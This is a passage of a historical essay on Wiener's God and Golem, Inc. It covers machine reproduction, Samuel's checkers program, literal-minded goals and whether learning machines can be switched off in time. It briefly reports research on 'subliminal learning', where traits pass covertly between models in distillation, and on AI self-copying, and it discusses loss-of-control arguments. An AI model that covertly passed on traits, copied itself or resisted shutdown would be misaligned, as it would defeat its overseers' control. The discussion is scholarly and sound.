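Wiener counted on copying errors to supply the variation for a kind of evolution, but the errors also accumulate, because each copy can serve as the next original. In the worked example, the measured coefficient of x had a standard error of about 0.12 with 10,000 samples. If every generation adds an independent error of this size, the variances add, so the typical error after n generations is 0.12√n. After 25 generations it is 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, and a coefficient that began at 2 could easily be 1.4 or 2.6. The procedure doesn't correct this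 drift, because each run measures only the immediate parent. Later errors would gradually erase a useful variation in the same way.

A digital description avoids this drift. A joint in von Neumann's chain either has a side piece or does not, so a copier that senses the joint a little inaccurately can still reproduce it exactly. When an error occurs, later copies preserve it exactly as well. DNA is digital in the same sense, and after proofreading and repair, a cell's copy contains roughly one error per billion letters.

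Wiener could have gained some of this advantage by giving his potentiometers fixed stops. If the coefficient of x could take only whole-number values, a measured 1.9 or 2.1 would go back to 2. Only an error above 0.5, more than four standard errors, would change the setting, and that would happen roughly once in 30,000 copies. However, the first copy of most machines would be less accurate, because their coefficients are not whole numbers.

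Two current practices in artificial intelligence can be compared with the two routes, although neither man discussed them. Copying a trained model's files is like von Neumann's copier, because a computer duplicates the numbers exactly without interpreting them. Distillation, in which engineers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is more like Wiener's procedure, except that the student's starting point can affect what it picks up. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning," in which a teacher with a preference for owls, for example, writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them acquires the preference. They found no such transfer between models with independent starting points. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it between different models, but it was usually much weaker.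 Among students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in initial weights and training data order. Using the same model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from its text. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also conclude that the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Researchers also test whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help.

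Natural selection also requires that some variants survive better than others, and Wiener's machines do not meet this condition on their own. The copies do not compete for anything, and the operator decides which of them to copy again, as a breeder does. As long as the operator uses the same kind of bank, every machine in the line has the same white boxes, so selection could only adjust a fixed list of coefficients. In von Neumann's design, by contrast, a longer description can specify a more complicated machine. He concluded that above some critical size, which he guessed to be in the millions of parts, a machine can make others more complicated than itself.

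## How Wiener judged the makers of such machines

Wiener grouped God's creation of man, the begetting of living things by their parents, and the copying of machines by machines as one order of phenomena, in which something makes another thing in its own image. But the God of Genesis intends to make His creature, while the black box in Wiener's procedure has no intentions and only supplies a behaviour for the white boxes to take on. This is one reason to accept his disclaimer that his machines are not a complete model of divine creation.

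Wiener's moral argument is about the people who build and run the apparatus, because they supply the intentions. He called the inventor of a game-playing machine "a limited creator." The word "limited" contradicts Hong (2004), who says in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that one implication of Wiener's book was that humans who made a learning machine became equivalent to God.

### A maker who loses to his machine

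Wiener asked whether a creator can play "a significant game with his own creature." He used the Devil's game against God in Job and *Paradise Lost* as an example, as well as one with a human creator, Arthur Samuel's checkers program.

In Wiener's description, such a program gives each legal move points for things like command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, multiplies each by a weight, and plays the move with the highest total. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds one winning trick can repeat it forever. A learning program reviews its past games and shifts the weights toward the factors that went with winning. Wiener's example was a change from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2 for command, mobility and pieces. If one move earns two points for command and nothing else, while another earns one for command, one for mobility and two for pieces, the second move scores higher under the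 old weights, by 21 to 18, and the first scores higher under the new ones, by 20 to 17.

Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The computer was given the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors with unknown weights. Some people replied that the designer had built all this intelligence into the machine. Wiener agreed that this was true in one sense, but pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it.

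The program was not a very strong player. Samuel said he was no checkers expert, and according to Wiener he could beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported in *Fortune* that by October 1964 the program was consistently beating him. In 1962 it won a famous game against a much better player, Robert Nealey. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes a later analysis of that game with Chinook, a far stronger program, which found that Nealey threw away a draw, Samuel's program then blundered, giving him another chance to draw, and he missed it. Wiener's point still holds, because it requires only that the maker lose to the machine, however badly both play.

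### What Wiener called sorcery

Wiener thought that two hundred years earlier the Inquisition would have condemned a scholar who claimed to make machines that could learn or reproduce themselves. He believed that many people in his own time felt the same disapproval toward cybernetics, and that it was misdirected. He called the study of automata and how to make them "a legitimate phase of human curiosity," so in his account building a machine that can copy itself is not a sin.

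Wiener explained the sin through the Black Mass, a sorcerer's parody of the Christian rite. The sorcerer agrees with the Church that only an ordained priest can turn bread into the body of Christ by consecrating it. The sorcerer's sin is to use a power that is good in itself for his own advantage. Wiener found the same sin in simony, the buying and selling of church offices and spiritual powers, named after Simon Magus, who in the Bible tries to buy the apostles' miraculous powers. Wiener had some sympathy for Simon, and compared his puzzlement to that of an industrialist whose flattering offer for an invention has just been turned down.

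Wiener proposed to call it simony or sorcery when people commit the modern sin of using "the magic of modern automatization" for personal profit or to unleash nuclear war. The pairing is odd, since the first part, taken literally, would condemn any business that installs a computer to save money. He also described the sin more generally as "the use of great powers for base purposes." That version is easier to defend, but Wiener gave no test for which purposes are base.

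Wiener thought that some motives for automating are sinful in themselves. His example was the gadget worshiper, an engineer or manager who admires machines because they are free of human limits on speed and accuracy. Such a person is impatient with people because they are unpredictable, and he picks meek subordinates. Machines delight him because they never talk back and need no consideration. Wiener knew the type best from American business but said that it existed under communism too.

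The gadget worshiper's other motive is to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to chance, to superiors or to a device that seems objective. Wiener admitted this was hard to prove in any particular case. He compared it to shipwrecked sailors drawing lots to decide whom to eat first, and to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. He also mentioned Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, whose defense was that he had followed orders. Wiener expected whoever pushed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

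Burck reported that David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had recently raised the same worry in *Science*, warning that a computer's neat, consistent judgments encourage people to escape responsibility. Burck replied that a company that surrendered its decisions to a machine would be an easy target for smarter competitors. This is a fair answer for mistakes that cost a company money, but competition cannot correct a decision to start a nuclear war.

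### Rabbi Löw and the Golem

Despite the title, Wiener mentioned the Golem in only two places. One is the closing comparison with the machine. In the other, he wrote that Rabbi Löw of Prague claimed to have brought the clay figure to life with incantations, and that the rabbi persuaded Emperor Rudolf II that he could turn base metals into gold.

Judah Loew was a real rabbi in sixteenth-century Prague, but there is no evidence that he made any such claim about a golem. According to an essay from the National Endowment for the Humanities, neither his works nor those of his contemporaries and disciples mention the legend, which first appeared in the early nineteenth century. In the early versions, his golem only did household chores such as fetching water and chopping wood. The alchemy may come from the legend's setting, since Jewish Museum Berlin's *Legendary Prague* describes Rudolf's age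 as inspired by magic and alchemy.

Older sources tell the story of a different rabbi, Eliyahu of Chełm, in Poland. Leiman, in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*, cites seventeenth- and eighteenth-century accounts in which the rabbi's golem kept growing until he feared that it would destroy the universe. When he removed the holy name from its forehead, it scarred his face before crumbling to dust. Wiener took his practical warnings from other tales, but this version would have suited him much better than the golem story he used, because the maker waits almost too long to stop his creature and gets hurt doing it.

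### Getting what you ask for

The grimmest of these tales is "The Monkey's Paw," a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A soldier back from India shows a family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where his son works tells the parents that the machinery has killed their son and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is offering them £200. They wish for their son back. When something knocks at the door at night, they use the last wish to send it away.

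Wiener's lesson was that magic grants literally what people ask for, not what they meant or should have asked for. He expected machines, especially those that learn, to behave the same way. His main example was a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. If its definition of victory leaves out the survival of its own side, the machine may pursue victory even when that would destroy its side. It could not be trained on real nuclear wars instead, because nobody had fought a war with atomic weapons on both sides, and fighting enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity.

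He had been giving this warning for years. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reports that he used "The Monkey's Paw" in a 1949 essay for *The New York Times* that the newspaper never published. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) put the warning in terms closer to engineering, saying that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started should first check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

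### Finding out too late

A badly stated wish does less harm if people can see where it is leading. They usually get what they want by feedback, comparing their progress with their aim and correcting course along the way. Wiener thought catastrophe became much more likely when the feedback was inside a machine that nobody could inspect until it had finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over.

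His 1960 article gives a more ordinary example, a bottle factory programmed to maximize production. The unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy 60,000. A weekly stock count would show 280,000 too many, but an owner who first looked after six months would find about 7.2 million.

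People often told Wiener that learning machines posed no new danger because we can always turn them off. "But can we?" he asked in 1961. To turn a machine off in time, someone has to know that the danger point has come, and even the person who built it may not. Arthur Samuel, for example, lost to the checkers program he had written. A fast machine may also finish before anyone can work out what the signs of trouble mean. In 1960 Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

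The operator could slow the machine down or have it stop for inspection. But this gives up some of the speed that made the machine attractive, and it helps only if the inspector can recognize a bad plan halfway through. Wiener had similar doubts about failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a broken pump empties itself instead of exploding. He called the technique possibly necessary but not sufficient, because it is useful against a danger that engineers already understand but has very little value against one that nobody has recognized.

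Wiener's remedy was to keep people involved. For translation, he suggested that a machine offer many possible versions of each sentence and that an expert choose among them, while the machine learned from the expert's corrections. He wanted doctors to use diagnostic machines in a similar way, and predicted that letting a machine complete the diagnosis without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths.

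### Why the copying machines came without a warning

All these warnings of Wiener's were about machines that learn or that pursue a badly stated goal. In his pages on reproduction, he never warned that machines might multiply out of control. He came closest in 1961, when he retold Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice." A boy enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot stop it. He breaks it in two, and each half goes on fetching water. Wiener drew no lesson about multiplication from this, and his 1960 and 1964 retellings left out the breaking of the broom.

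Wiener's copying method gave him little reason to worry, because the machines cannot multiply faster than people build the copying equipment. Von Neumann's self-building machine would not have this limit as long as it could find parts.

### Butler, Samuel and Good

The fear of machines that reproduce is older than Wiener. In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler included a mock treatise arguing that machines already have a reproductive system, because they systematically make other machines. It is no objection that they need human help, the treatise continues, since red clover needs bumblebees in order to reproduce. That would have been a useful reply to critics of Wiener's copying method, but in 1960 he cited Butler only for the prediction that machines might come to dominate mankind. (The quip about the hen and the egg, which Wiener attributed to either Shaw or Butler, is also Butler's.)

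In that article Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers." He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but thought they might not understand it until long after it had finished its task. He also compared intelligent machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman owners.

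Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. In its central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie," has no will, and puts out nothing that people have not put in, apart from rare malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

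Samuel's argument about the will is a good reply to the comparison with slaves, which suggests that a machine might have aims of its own. It does not answer the warning about machines that follow instructions literally. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by following his instructions exactly. Trouble can also start with what Samuel called "subsidiary" intentions, because a programmer can choose a goal without foreseeing every step that follows from it. Both men accepted that people can in principle understand their machines, but they disagreed about whether the understanding would come in time, and Samuel's argument does not settle that.

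Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man." Two years later he told Burck that computers would one day design and build more powerful computers, but only after people had shown them how, so people would necessarily stay in control. In his 1981 comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. But Wiener had mostly warned about giving machines decisions that people could not check in time. The computers of 1981 had made few such decisions, so their good record was weak evidence against him.

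The British statistician I. J. Good linked machine-building to loss of control in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a machine better than itself, which could do the same, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. He said the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. By contrast, the machine copies Wiener described are at best as good as the original, apart from chance variations.

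### What readers took from the book

Hong writes that *God and Golem, Inc.* was widely read and reviewed. In 1964 The Harvard Crimson called it "both fascinating and frustrating." The reviewer thought that Wiener treated religion as secondary to the practical problems of living with machines, and that readers without advanced mathematics could not follow many of his points. The second complaint applies to the copying argument, which Wiener had told readers they could skip.

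Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, proposed naming a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, after the Golem. According to the National Library of Israel, Chaim Pekeris, who led the project, agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name. Scholem did so on June 17, 1965, and compared the computer with Rabbi Loew's Golem. Lilla's *Ignorance and Bliss* gives the full name as Golem Aleph, or Golem No. 1, but dates the speech to 1969.

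Later writers have quoted the warnings more often than the copying argument. The Marginalian (2019) and Nemenyi's *Robot Makes Free* (2023) both quote Wiener's statement that the future will not be "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us. Freethink also focuses on his warnings and his dispute with Samuel. But the publisher's description from Penguin Random House quotes his claim that machines can make others in their own image, and Jewish Philosophy Place's *Cybernetics (God and Golem)* (2012) mentions both machines that reproduce and the gadget worshipers.

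About sixty years after Scholem's speech, *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?* in the Atlanta Jewish Times praised his foresight. It described a golem that takes its orders too literally as an example of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The column also raised Wiener's 1961 question of whether people could turn such a system off in time.
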